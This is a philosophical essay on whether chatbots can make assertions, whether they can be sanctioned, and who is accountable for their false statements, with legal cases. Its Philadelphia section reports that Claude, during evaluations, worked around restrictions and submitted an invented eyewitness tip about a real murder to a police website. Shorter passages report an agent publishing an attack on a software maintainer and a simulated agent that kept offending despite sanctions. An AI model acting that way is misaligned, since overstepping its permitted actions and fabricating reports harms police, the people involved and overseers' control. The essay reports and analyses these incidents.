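In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for being able to assert. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. They include the sanction requirement because they think assertion is a social practice governed by norms. The right sort of fine-tuning may be enough to give a chatbot's outputs the descriptive function, so their case against chatbots being able to assert depends on the sanction requirement.

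As Williams and Bayne explain, Butlin and Viebahn think people can sanction a speaker only if three conditions hold:

1. the people it talks to keep track of its credibility;
2. it is sensitive to the fact that they do;
3. losing credibility is bad for it.

A pharmacist normally meets all three conditions. If she gives a wrong answer about two medicines, her colleagues remember it. She knows this, so she checks more carefully next time, and she is worse off for having lost their trust.

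Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can keep track of a chatbot's credibility by noting how often it is right and whether it contradicts itself. They also think some chatbots may be sensitive to this, because human raters' judgements shape a model's behaviour during fine-tuning. This gives the pharmacy's chatbot too much credit, because the raters aren't the pharmacy's customers, and customers' complaints normally don't change the model.

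Their main objection is that losing credibility isn't bad for the chatbot. In a passage that Löhr quotes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, they consider Google's language model LaMDA and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. People can give these systems' answers low ratings and feed the ratings back, but the systems "do not have interests of their own", so nothing can be good or bad for them.

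To show that tracking and sensitivity aren't enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a feedback button. People press the button when a reading is wrong, and after a certain number of presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. So people keep track of its accuracy, and it responds. Yet it seems implausible that pressing the button sanctions the thermometer, or that the thermometer asserts that the room is at 21 degrees. Butlin and Viebahn think this is because the thermometer loses nothing when a reading is wrong. But the thermometer also can't explain a reading, or do anything else with language, so the example doesn't show which of these lacks matters.

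### What it takes to have something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn don't offer a theory of interests, but they suggest that to have interests a system would probably have to be conscious, or to care about some properties of itself or its surroundings. Both are naturally understood as mental states. So saying that the chatbot has interests, or that it can't be sanctioned because it has none, relies on a view about its mind. The fourth premise was meant not to depend on such views, and it doesn't in the pharmacy's case.

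Caring might be easier to establish than consciousness, if consistent preferences in behaviour are enough. Daily Nous (2025), a philosophy news site, reports that Anthropic published a welfare assessment of its Claude 4 models, conducted partly by Eleos AI, an organisation run by the philosophers Rob Long and Patrick Butlin. The assessment found that Claude showed consistent behavioural preferences. But a system could prefer some tasks to others and still have no stake in being believed, just as a person who prefers gardening to chess needn't mind if people distrust her opinions about medicines. For distrust to be a sanction, the chatbot would have to care about its credibility or about something it needs credibility to get.

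Researchers could test whether a model minds losing credibility by seeing whether it gives up something it prefers in order to keep a good rating. *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of how language models represent harm to themselves, points out that earlier behavioural tests often had no matching task without emotional content and didn't require the model to give anything up for the action that was supposed to bring relief. This made it hard to tell whether a model was seeking relief, repeating itself or just favouring a particular tool. A credibility test should similarly include a number unrelated to credibility, to see whether the model protects that too. Even a clear result wouldn't persuade someone who thinks only conscious beings have interests.

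It is tempting to find the cost in training itself, since a false answer earns a low reward. In a common form of reinforcement learning, each output changes the model's internal numbers, θ, by

Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log p,

where R is the reward, p is the probability that the model gave to that output, and ∇ log p is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. The constant α sets the size of the step. The developers can choose any constant for b without affecting the average change. So a developer who awards 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one trains the model, on average, exactly as if the awards were 2 and 0. Only the first scheme looks like punishment, but the two have the same effect, so a minus sign is no evidence that anything bad has happened to the system. It isn't evidence against it either. Psychologists use similar equations for rats that learn from electric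 shocks, and the shocks hurt.

### Whether a sanction has to hurt

A sanction might not need to be unpleasant. Weiner (2020), in *A Credibility-Backed Norm for Testimony*, treats one common kind of sanction as the loss of a power or privilege under rules about when taking it away is proper. A hockey player who makes an illegal check sits out for two minutes. A driver who wrecks her car by driving badly also loses the power to drive it, but this isn't a sanction, because nobody takes that power away under a rule. In testimony, the power is getting people to believe what one says, and false testimony makes it appropriate for hearers to believe the speaker less in future. Losing part of a power is enough, as when a footballer gets a yellow card. Hearers needn't see themselves as punishing anyone, so customers who stop believing the chatbot might be sanctioning it.

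However, some losses don't matter to anybody. Under Jewish dietary law, a cook who heats milk in a pot can no longer use the pot for kosher meat, but that is hardly a sanction if the cook never planned to. Weiner doesn't want the existence of a norm to depend on a particular cook's intentions, so he counts a loss as a sanction if people who do that type of act typically intend to keep using the power they lose. Cooks in a kosher meat restaurant usually plan to keep cooking meat in their pots, so heating milk there brings a real sanction, even if a particular cook has no such plan.

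This would let people sanction a speaker without knowing her intentions, but it still relies on the intentions of speakers in general. If the chatbot's output counts as testimony, losing credibility is a sanction, because people who testify typically intend to be believed again. If the output belongs to a separate type, machine output, there may be no typical intention to appeal to. But Butlin and Viebahn wanted sanctions to help answer a question close to whether the output is testimony. Weiner offers only sufficient conditions, written for people, so they don't settle the matter.

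*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) lists four functions of sanctions: deterrence, satisfying people's need to see justice done, removing a faulty system from operation, and reform. The paper argues that societies can make AI systems sanctionable without deciding whether they are conscious, much as maritime courts can seize and sell a ship whose owners are out of reach. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because selling the ship takes something from its owners. But removal and reform clearly don't require anyone to suffer.

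A penalty deters only if its target responds to the prospect of it. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about legal liability for AI agents, that response doesn't require fear. An agent is goal-oriented if it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, and "wanting" a goal can mean no more than that. On this view, a penalty could work by interfering with the agent's goal, whether or not the agent feels anything.

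Sanctions sometimes fail to deter AI agents. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Its profile told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty. Those instructions make Anchor a poor guide to agents in general. But it could read its sanctions, so the ability to understand a penalty evidently isn't enough to deter an agent. *Guardrails Between Agents* suggests that deterrence may depend more on the goals an agent is given than on what happens to it.

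### Retraining, withdrawal and a lower score

Suppose a regulator suspends a pharmacist for three months for careless advice. She loses income and understands why, and fear of a second suspension makes her more careful even when nobody is checking. Her colleagues become more careful too. The pharmacy and the software firm can do several things to the chatbot that look similar.

Retraining is the sanction closest to reform. It may well work better than suspension, because the firm changes the faulty behaviour directly instead of hoping that a bad experience will change it. But the prospect of punishment can make the pharmacist more careful before anyone punishes her, while retraining makes the chatbot safer only afterwards, unless its outputs somehow depend on the prospect of being retrained. Training it on customers' ratings may also make it more sycophantic.

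Withdrawing the chatbot from service protects customers immediately, and resembles striking a pharmacist off the register. But a pharmacist can't return the next day as a different person. Leibo and colleagues point out that a sanctioned AI agent could copy itself and acquire new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted business sometimes close it and start a "phoenix company". They suggest permanent identifiers, or deposits that an agent forfeits when it breaks the rules. Withdrawal also comes too late for the kind of quasi-agent Chalmers describes, which lasts no longer than its conversation.

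Weiner's account would lead us to expect a lower reputation score. If the website showed that the chatbot had been wrong about one interaction in twelve, customers would rely on it less. The chatbot would lose influence, but this wouldn't change its answers. The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* says that people who assert something publicly should stake some of their reputation on it. Here, only the pharmacy and the firm are known to mind losing that stake.

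In *Words Without Consequence*, Roy (2026) argues that speech by language models lacks any such anchor. Legal penalties and loss of reputation presuppose "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse" (quoted in MIT News). Engineers could provide some of that continuity by giving a system a lasting memory and a fixed identity, and they could also give it something to lose. Leibo and colleagues cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that the threat of losing property could deter AI systems with property rights, as it deters companies. An agent that paid for its own computing time might become more careful if each false claim cost it money. But Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer could likewise pay for its batteries from a deposit that shrank with every wrong reading. Even though the deposit could be taken away, there would still be no obvious reason to think that the loss made the thermometer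 worse off.

So whether a sanction has to hurt depends on what people want from it. A customer who wants correct answers needs only the change in behaviour, and retraining can provide that. A stake gives her something further, a reason to expect care in cases that nobody has tested, because the speaker will suffer for a mistake. Extensive testing might give her as much confidence. It wouldn't give her anyone who had put something at risk by telling her that the medicines were safe, and that is arguably part of what it means to give one's word. (Sparrow and Flenady, who tie responsibility to remorse, would say that none of these measures punishes the chatbot.)

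### Toddlers and proto-asserters

Williams and Bayne draw a milder conclusion from the same facts. They call a chatbot a "proto-asserter" because it meets some of the conditions for assertion and not others. They compare it to a toddler. If a parent asks her what she did today and she says "zoo!", it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may have only a vague idea of what her words mean and of what her listener knows. She can learn from corrections such as "That's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros", but she isn't sensitive to her reputation in the way an adult is, and losing credibility isn't bad for her in any robust sense. Williams and Bayne liken her to a child who can take a few unsteady steps but isn't quite a walker yet.

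Applied strictly, Butlin and Viebahn's conditions would exclude toddlers as well as chatbots. Williams and Bayne think it makes more sense to say that toddlers and chatbots each have some features of an asserter, though different ones. They cite evidence that language models contain states somewhat like beliefs and intentions. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found directions in the activations of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true, and shifting the activations made the models treat false statements as true. Todd and colleagues (2023) found compact internal states that stand for tasks, such as translating into Spanish or naming a country's capital. Intervening on these states could start or stop the task across many texts, which is a little like what an intention does.

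The self-recalibrating thermometer seems to be a problem for this view. It meets two of the three conditions for being sanctioned, so it might also count as a proto-asserter, which would leave the term with very little meaning. Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks the many other features of assertion. It can't defend or explain a reading, it doesn't switch between stating, asking and pretending, and it has no abstract states resembling beliefs. They think that if engineers added all of these, it would seem less obvious that the thermometer isn't even a proto-asserter.

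This reply works well against the example, because it explains without mentioning interests why the thermometer seems so unlike a speaker. It works less well against the condition the example was meant to support. A toddler may not care about her credibility, but she cares about many other things and may be upset if nobody believes her, whereas the chatbot may care about nothing. Understanding and belief plausibly come in degrees, so a chatbot can have some of each, but a thing with no interests has nothing at all to lose. Someone neutral about AI minds can therefore accept that chatbots share much of an asserter's behaviour, but should leave open whether they have anything to lose.

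### Whether accountability comes in degrees

Some philosophers think asserting doesn't come in degrees. Williams and Bayne quote Green and Michel's 2022 article *What Might Machines Mean?*: "Promising, asserting, appointing and betting are qualitative rather than quantitative notions." This has some plausibility, since someone who stops halfway through signing a lease hasn't half rented the flat. But it seems equally odd to suppose that a child can't assert anything on Monday and is a full asserter by Tuesday, and Williams and Bayne find a gradual account of her development much more attractive.

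These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because an ability can grow gradually even if the status it leads to is all or nothing. A learner's driving improves week by week, but she either has a licence or doesn't. Assertion may have developed in a similar way. Green (2023), in *On the Genealogy and Potential Abuse of Assertoric Norms*, argues that the commitment involved in asserting has several dimensions, and that separating them lets us form hypotheses about the practices assertion evolved from. A practice with only some of those dimensions could be a forerunner of assertion without being a partial form of it.

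Accountability is a matter of degree, since it has several parts and a party can have some without the others. Enforcement can range from a raised eyebrow to a lawsuit, and Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, describes the norm for assertion as a rule that we enforce "however mildly or strongly". The range of subjects also varies. A pharmacy trainee might have to answer for what she says about opening hours but refer every question about drug interactions to someone else. It would be a mistake to combine all this into one score, because a chatbot could then make up for having nothing at stake by defending its claims fluently, even though a fluent defence may be what leads a customer to trust a false answer.

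Löhr would go further and widen the concept of responsibility to cover sophisticated chatbots, because the alternative is to say that they don't really speak, which would leave us without words for what they do. We could use the word that way, but doing so wouldn't give a chatbot anything to lose. It also shouldn't make the people around the chatbot less responsible, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to be divided among them. If a four-year-old tells a visitor that the family's dog never bites, and it bites him, her parents can't excuse themselves by saying that she is becoming responsible for what she says.

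## People and companies who answer for what a system says

Unlike its chatbot, the pharmacy has something to lose, because a court can order it to pay damages and customers can take their prescriptions elsewhere. So the fourth premise, that people can impose consequences without knowing anything about a system's inner life, looks safest when the consequences fall on people and companies. But imposing consequences on someone isn't enough to hold them accountable for a claim. Nobody at the pharmacy wrote "Yes, you can safely take these together" or read it before the customer did, so there has to be some reason why the pharmacy should defend that sentence or retract it.

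### Speaking through someone else

One popular answer is that the pharmacy made the claim itself, through the chatbot. In a proxy assertion, one party, the principal, asserts something through another, as a company does through a spokesperson. Philip Nickel applied this idea to machines in 2013. As Williams and Bayne describe it, his model is a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. The father is responsible for what she says, so if she tells the shopkeeper that he will pay on Friday, he has to pay on Friday.

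Nickel thinks that responsibility for a machine's speech likewise lies with persons or companies, "or with nobody at all". We can treat the machine as a proxy and look for the person or company it speaks for, but we may not find one.

Green and Michel give the example of a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses all the notices in advance, so each one is the department's own statement that a particular driver broke the law, even if no officer has heard of that driver. Arora's broader version also counts talking clocks and thermometers as making proxy assertions. When a clock on a station platform announces that it is noon, presumably the railway company is telling passengers the time.

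The idea that an organisation could assert something none of its members has ever thought about is odd on a Gricean account, because the police department has no intention concerning this driver's beliefs, only a general wish that people believe its notices. The idea is much less odd if asserting means taking on a commitment. Someone who signs a blank cheque owes whatever amount the holder writes in. Similarly, when an airline's software sets a fare of £212, the airline has to sell the seat at that price even if no employee has seen the figure.

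The airline example also helps with a worry that Williams and Bayne take from Freiman, which is that an algorithm generates a chatbot's outputs with no direct human involvement. This distinguishes them from a recorded "Please mind the gap", or from Siri reading out a text from your brother. But no human was directly involved in setting the £212 price either, and the airline is still the one offering the seat.

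The pharmacy can endorse all of its chatbot's answers even though it knows that some will be false. Authors do something similar when they write in a preface that any remaining errors are their own. They stand behind every sentence in the book while expecting that a few are wrong. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that asserting something means expressing a belief in it, but there is nothing strange about committing to many claims and having to correct some of them.

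### Chatbots with no clear principal

Williams and Bayne object that a typical conversation with a general-purpose chatbot has no clear principal. Suppose someone at home asks one whether to prune roses in March, and it says yes. The company that trained the model has no view about roses. The people who rated its outputs have probably never seen this one, and the people who wrote the gardening books in its training data weren't talking to this gardener. Löhr quotes Green and Michel as saying that such systems speak on behalf of the engineers who designed them. That is hard to believe even of the traffic fines, since engineers can't fine anybody.

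Williams and Bayne accept that the police department is a clearer case, but they think a theory that works only for such cases loses much of its appeal, because they want to explain why chatbots in general seem to make assertions. The narrower theory is still useful for working out who must answer for a claim, because it suggests asking whether somebody put the system forward to speak for them on that kind of question.

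By putting a chatbot in its help window, the pharmacy took on responsibility for what the chatbot says about medicines. If a customer asks it who won the 1998 World Cup and it wrongly names Brazil, the pharmacy may be embarrassed, but it would be strange to accuse the pharmacy of making a false claim about football. Other cases fall in between, such as a customer asking whether a lump on her neck needs a doctor. The pharmacy didn't install the chatbot to answer that question, but it could have expected someone to ask. A company that doesn't want to answer for such replies can prevent its chatbot from discussing the subject.

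### Conduits and spokespeople

Another objection comes from Butlin and Viebahn, who distinguish two kinds of proxy. An actor who reads a company's recall notice over a loudspeaker is only a conduit and asserts nothing herself. A press officer who takes questions has more freedom and has to work out what her employer would say. Butlin and Viebahn think she makes her own assertions about what her employer believes. She therefore needs the mental capacities that assertion requires, and people can sanction her if she misrepresents her employer.

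As Williams and Bayne explain, a chatbot doesn't fit either description well. Nobody wrote its replies, so treating it as a conduit ignores how much it contributes. But if it is like the press officer, it must understand questions and have the right attitudes, and the proxy view was appealing because it didn't require any of this of machines.

This is a good objection to the proxy view as a theory of what chatbots do, but it has less bearing on what the pharmacy owes. The company has to correct the mistake whether the press officer wrongly announces that the recalled tablets are harmless or the actor misreads "do not take" as "do take". Its duty is much the same in both cases, so the customer can demand a correction from the pharmacy without deciding which kind of proxy the chatbot is.

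Both descriptions are also based on human proxies, who all have minds, including the eight-year-old buying flour. A system that composes new sentences and perhaps understands none of them has no close human parallel. It may be a third kind of proxy, but defenders of the view would have to show that a third kind is possible.

### What Alexa owes and what Amazon owes

Löhr accepts that some machines are proxies but argues that what a sophisticated chatbot owes its user can differ from what its maker owes. He imagines Alexa 2.0, a future version of Amazon's voice assistant that runs the kitchen, chats at any hour and adapts to its owner. Amazon warns buyers in the manual that Alexa is still learning and may need a year to get to know them. Then several things go wrong:

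- The owner orders chocolate and receives socks.
- Alexa says that the sun is shining when it isn't.
- The owner tells Alexa to turn on the oven at six, and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault and explain that Alexa still makes mistakes and has to learn from them.
- Alexa promises to buy a new product as soon as it comes out, and doesn't. Amazon can check whether the program is working properly, but can't discover why Alexa failed.

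Löhr thinks Amazon owes the apology for the socks, because the customer's contract was with Amazon and Alexa only passed on the order. In the other cases he thinks a complaint to Amazon would be out of place. If the mistakes continued for months, Amazon would be responsible for selling a defective product, but the complaint would be about the product rather than any one sentence.

Yet Alexa told the owner something false, and Löhr holds that a speaker owes the truth to the particular person she is talking to. The whole community can hold a drunk driver to account for injuring a pedestrian, but if a friend wrongly tells you that the bank is open on Sundays, normally only you can complain. Somebody therefore seems to owe the owner an apology for the remark about the sun, but Alexa doesn't seem capable of owing one and, in Löhr's view, Amazon doesn't owe one either. He calls this a "speech act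 responsibility gap".

The sunshine case is persuasive partly because so little is at stake. If Alexa had said that the two medicines were safe together, "It's still learning" would be a terrible reply. A company that sells a system which is still learning about blood thinners has decided to let its customers bear the risk of the system's mistakes. Besides, Amazon is answering a challenge when it gives that reply. It explains what happened and offers an excuse, which the owner can accept or reject. Löhr may have shown that Amazon isn't to blame for the cold dinner, but a party can owe an explanation without being to blame.

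The fact that the duty is to a particular person doesn't help Löhr's case either. Amazon's duty over the socks is also to a particular person, and companies take on such duties whenever they accept an order. The sunshine case seems to differ because there is no sign that Amazon put Alexa forward to speak for it about the weather. If Amazon advertised "our weather reports, read by Alexa", the owner could reasonably complain to Amazon.

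This gap is why Löhr would widen the concept of responsibility rather than deny that chatbots speak, which he thinks would leave us without words for what they do. But denying it would limit us less than he suggests. People say "The clock says noon" without supposing that the clock owes them anything, and we can say, clumsily but clearly, that Alexa produced a sentence that people use for making promises. Widening the concept, on the other hand, might achieve little. In the oven case, a "responsible" Alexa would presumably apologise and adjust its behaviour, but it can already do both without being called responsible, and the owner's dinner would still be cold.

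### The lift that learned

Löhr's gap derives from one that Andreas Matthias described in 2004. In an example that Löhr quotes, the lifts in an office tower learn from the building's traffic how to shorten waiting times. One day a lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which causes considerable financial damage. The manufacturer points out that it could neither predict nor control what the lift did, because the lift had changed its own settings since it began operating. If people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, nobody seems to be responsible for the loss. Matthias adds that the manufacturer might be at fault for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he regards that as a different point.

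Critics such as Tigard, and Köhler and colleagues, reply that these are simply accidents, and that things sometimes go wrong without anyone being to blame. Another standard example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber car hit in 2018. Many philosophers thought nobody could fairly answer for it, but the human driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The punishment doesn't prove that the driver was the right person to blame, but it makes the case a poor example of a harm that nobody answers for.

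Löhr argues that critics can't dismiss false statements in the same way, because an assertion must have somebody who is committed to it, while an accident may have no culprit. This difference is real, but it can also be used against him. If every assertion has a committed speaker and nobody is committed to the remark about the sun, then the remark wasn't an assertion. In that case no speaker is missing, and the false weather report is an accident involving words. The gap appears only if we hold that Alexa asserted something, that assertions require a committed party, and that there was none. These claims can't all be true, so we have to give up at least one. The pharmacy's customer doesn't have to decide which, because she relied on the sentence where the pharmacy had invited her to.

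Matthias also conflates foreseeing a particular mistake with foreseeing that there will be mistakes. In the earlier calculation for the pharmacy's chatbot, about one "yes" in 190 concerned a dangerous pair of medicines. If the chatbot says "yes" 50,000 times a year, the pharmacy can expect more than 260 dangerous answers. It can't predict which customers will get them, but it can reduce the total by restricting the chatbot or not using it. Each dangerous answer may be an accident, but the pharmacy chose to run a service that would produce hundreds of them. The point Matthias sets aside as a different one may therefore be most of what the customer needs.

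### Vouching for a machine

A person can adopt a machine's output as her own assertion, even if it was nobody's assertion at first. Sparrow and Flenady call this "vouching" and offer it as a way to cope with what they call the testimony gap, the lack of a responsible speaker behind a machine's outputs. Someone who vouches for a machine treats its outputs as claims that she may have to answer for. Sparrow and Flenady think we rarely notice the gap because somebody has nearly always vouched for the machines we use. A mother who reads her child's temperature from a thermometer thinks she is trusting the thermometer, but she is also trusting the people who made and tested it.

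A person who vouches for a machine's claim can't hand the duty to defend it back to the machine. If someone disputes the claim, saying that it came from the machine may excuse her, but it doesn't support the claim. To support it, she must give reasons for relying on the machine.

Sparrow and Flenady think the wider community has to judge whether a person is suitably placed and qualified to vouch, and that technical knowledge alone doesn't determine this. She will usually need some way of telling whether the machine is working, but she needn't be able to explain how it works. It may be enough that she has watched it for a long time and that her peers respect her judgement. Belonging to a professional association can help establish this.

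Even an expert's word may not cover everything that needs justifying. Sparrow and Flenady discuss police forces that use machine learning to predict crime. If officers treat the predictions as grounds for arresting people from a vulnerable, long over-policed minority, an engineer who certifies the system as reliable hasn't justified the arrests. The community can also change its mind about whom and what to rely on, much as judges revise earlier decisions, so Sparrow and Flenady say the gap can only be "plastered over".

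It isn't obvious who could vouch for the pharmacy's chatbot. The software firm's engineers understand the system but not the medicines. A pharmacist understands the medicines but has never seen most of the conversations. Suppose she checks a random sample of 300 answers and finds no mistakes. If 1% of all the answers were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 answers without a mistake. At five minutes each, that is 250 hours of work. She could then vouch for the chatbot as a source that is rarely wrong. She still couldn't vouch in the same way for the answer that put the customer in hospital, because she might never have seen it.

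Sparrow and Flenady worry that people who want to rely on a machine will hold somebody responsible for its outputs even if she never agreed to vouch for them, or couldn't have vouched for them because she didn't know how the machine reached them. Suppose the pharmacy makes a junior pharmacist responsible for the chatbot and sends her 400 answers to approve in an eight-hour shift. She has 72 seconds for each answer and no authority to switch the chatbot off. Nguyen and colleagues call this "nominal responsibility", in which a person is responsible on paper but lacks the power to intervene. Blaming her for a bad answer would give the customer someone to hold responsible, but the managers who set the quota would avoid blame.

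The pharmacy can't complain of unfairness so easily. It couldn't check every answer before a customer read it, but it chose to offer answers it couldn't check. It could have limited the chatbot to pairs of medicines that a pharmacist had already reviewed. Being unable to check a claim is a good reason not to vouch for it, so it is a poor excuse for a company that presented the claim to customers anyway.

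### Why journals want human authors

Scientific journals require something like vouching before they publish a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires an author to have contributed substantially to the work, helped to draft or critically revise it, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of it. The ICMJE and the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) both rule out chatbots as authors because chatbots can't take responsibility for the work. Both organizations hold the human authors responsible for anything in the paper that an AI tool produced.

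Miller challenges this reasoning, arguing that a language model could take responsibility by learning from its errors. But COPE also gives a reason that Miller's argument doesn't address, which is that AI tools aren't legal entities and so can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. An editor can apply this reason without any opinion about a system's mental states, though it would stop applying if a legislature gave AI systems the relevant legal standing.

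Researchers who write a paper with AI use it differently from Green and Michel's police department, which endorses notices that nobody has read. The ICMJE expects researchers to review and edit a chatbot's text carefully before they submit it, since the text can sound authoritative and still be wrong. They read the text and then make the claims themselves, so the chatbot isn't speaking for them as a proxy.

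Under the ICMJE's fourth condition, authors agree to be accountable for ensuring that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part of the work are properly investigated and resolved. A statistician on a large medical paper can keep that promise even though she can't personally verify what happened in the laboratory. The pharmacy could ask something similar of the pharmacist in charge of its chatbot. She would guarantee that somebody competent investigated each complaint. That is fairer to ask of an individual than a guarantee that every answer was true, provided the pharmacy gives her the time and authority to do it. The company would still be responsible for the customer's hospital bill.

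The rules work less well when an AI system does most of the research. The paper that settled the invariant subspace problem is signed "Claude, Anthropic", and a journal that followed the rules would require different authors. Anthropic's researchers can answer questions about the proof, but an editor might doubt that checking a model's argument counts as a substantial contribution. If so, the paper has no eligible author, because the model can't be accountable and the researchers didn't contribute enough. Journals could solve this by letting someone sign as a guarantor without claiming to have done the work.

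### The false tip in Philadelphia

Principals and authors at least want the system to make some kind of claim, but on 18 July 2026 an AI model made one that nobody had wanted. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the form and submitted it, writing "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) describes the tip as an invented eyewitness account of a real killing.

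The tip stayed in the website's records, but the notification went to spam and never reached the police. Novaknown reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and police officials met its representatives (*AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, 2026).

Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report covers several kinds of incident, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact", and wrote that it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works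 around a restriction when it can't complete a task, and said it was changing Claude's training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

It would be absurd to say that Anthropic had told the police, through Claude, that it had witnessed a murder. Nobody at Anthropic had endorsed such tips in advance or would have vouched for this one afterwards, and the supposed witness didn't exist. If the tip was a proxy assertion, it had no principal, and responsibility for it as an assertion seems to lie, in Nickel's words, "with nobody at all".

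Even so, Anthropic had to answer to the police. The police couldn't sensibly ask the company "How do you know?" about the killing, but they could ask how the tip had come about and what the company would do to prevent another. They also passed judgement in public, saying that technology companies must take "all appropriate steps necessary" to stop their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement. Anthropic answered for its decision to let a model act on live websites and never had to defend the claim itself. So a company can be accountable for the consequences of a false statement even if the statement isn't its own. The police didn't have to decide whether Claude had meant to deceive them.

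The case is less reassuring about how such accountability begins, because the police had the tip in their records for 81 days before they learned from Anthropic where it came from. If a detective had read it in July, she might have spent days looking for the witness. The changes to training and web access were also Anthropic's own decisions, although public criticism may have encouraged them.

When an OpenClaw agent published its attack on a software maintainer, nobody took Anthropic's role of answering for what the system said. Nguyen and colleagues report that the agent's operator could not be identified for more than a week. The software's developers, the model's provider and the plug-in developers had all contributed, under a licence that disclaimed liability. The agent's human-looking identity came from the system's default settings, so the operator need not have planned a disguise.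 The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly in discussions that linked directly to its blog.

An unidentified operator isn't a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because there is a person who could answer. But this made no practical difference to the maintainer, who had nobody to question. The Philadelphia police would have been in the same position if they had read the tip and Anthropic had said nothing about its logs.

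## How the law treats false statements by a system without intentions

Someone who sues a person or company over a chatbot's false statement may have to prove what the defendant knew or intended. If a court had to find that knowledge or intention in the chatbot, it could not assign legal accountability without first settling whether the chatbot has a mind. Courts have so far avoided this question by examining what the people and companies behind the system knew or intended, or by applying rules that don't require proof of anyone's state of mind.

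### Whose state of mind a court examines

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for certain harms, however careful it was. If a faulty kettle burns a customer, the court considers the fault and the injury rather than anyone's state of mind, so the manufacturer can be liable even if it did not know about the fault.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. It sounds like a kind of inattention, but courts judge it by comparing what the defendant did with what a reasonable person or business would have done in the same position. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. It is negligent to leave out a precaution if

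B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. In the earlier calculation, the pharmacy's chatbot gave about 260 dangerous answers a year. If one in 50 of these put a customer in hospital at a cost of $30,000, the expected harm would be about $156,000. An automatic check that prevented nine tenths of this would save about $140,000. A pharmacy that refused to spend $20,000 on the check would be negligent by Hand's formula, whatever its managers were thinking. Courts rarely have such tidy figures, but the comparison is still about conduct.

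Other claims depend on what somebody knew. In American defamation law, a public figure who sues over a false and damaging statement must prove "actual malice". As Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains, this requires clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or was aware that it probably was. It does not require ill will. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence. The US Supreme Court introduced the actual-malice rule in 1964 in a case against a newspaper, and it looked for the knowledge in the people responsible for publishing the statement. Newspaper staff read what they print, but nobody at an AI company reads most of what its chatbot produces.

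### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when he asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada said elsewhere on its website that it gave no such refunds after travel, and it refused to pay. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

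The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it gave him untrue or misleading information through the chatbot, that it was negligent, and that he relied on the information and lost money. The only one of these elements that involves a state of mind is Moffatt's reliance. The tribunal made these findings without knowing what kind of program the chatbot was, because Air Canada hadn't described it.

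Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The same reply would work if the chatbot had a mind, as human staff do, because employers are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. Air Canada would probably have owed the same $650.88 if the chatbot had understood what it said.

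The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* doesn't bind other courts. Sookman (2024) calls it an incremental development of earlier law, which had already held people liable for pre-programmed automated tools.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI for defamation in a case that involved all three levels of fault. A journalist called Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and the summary falsely stated that Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

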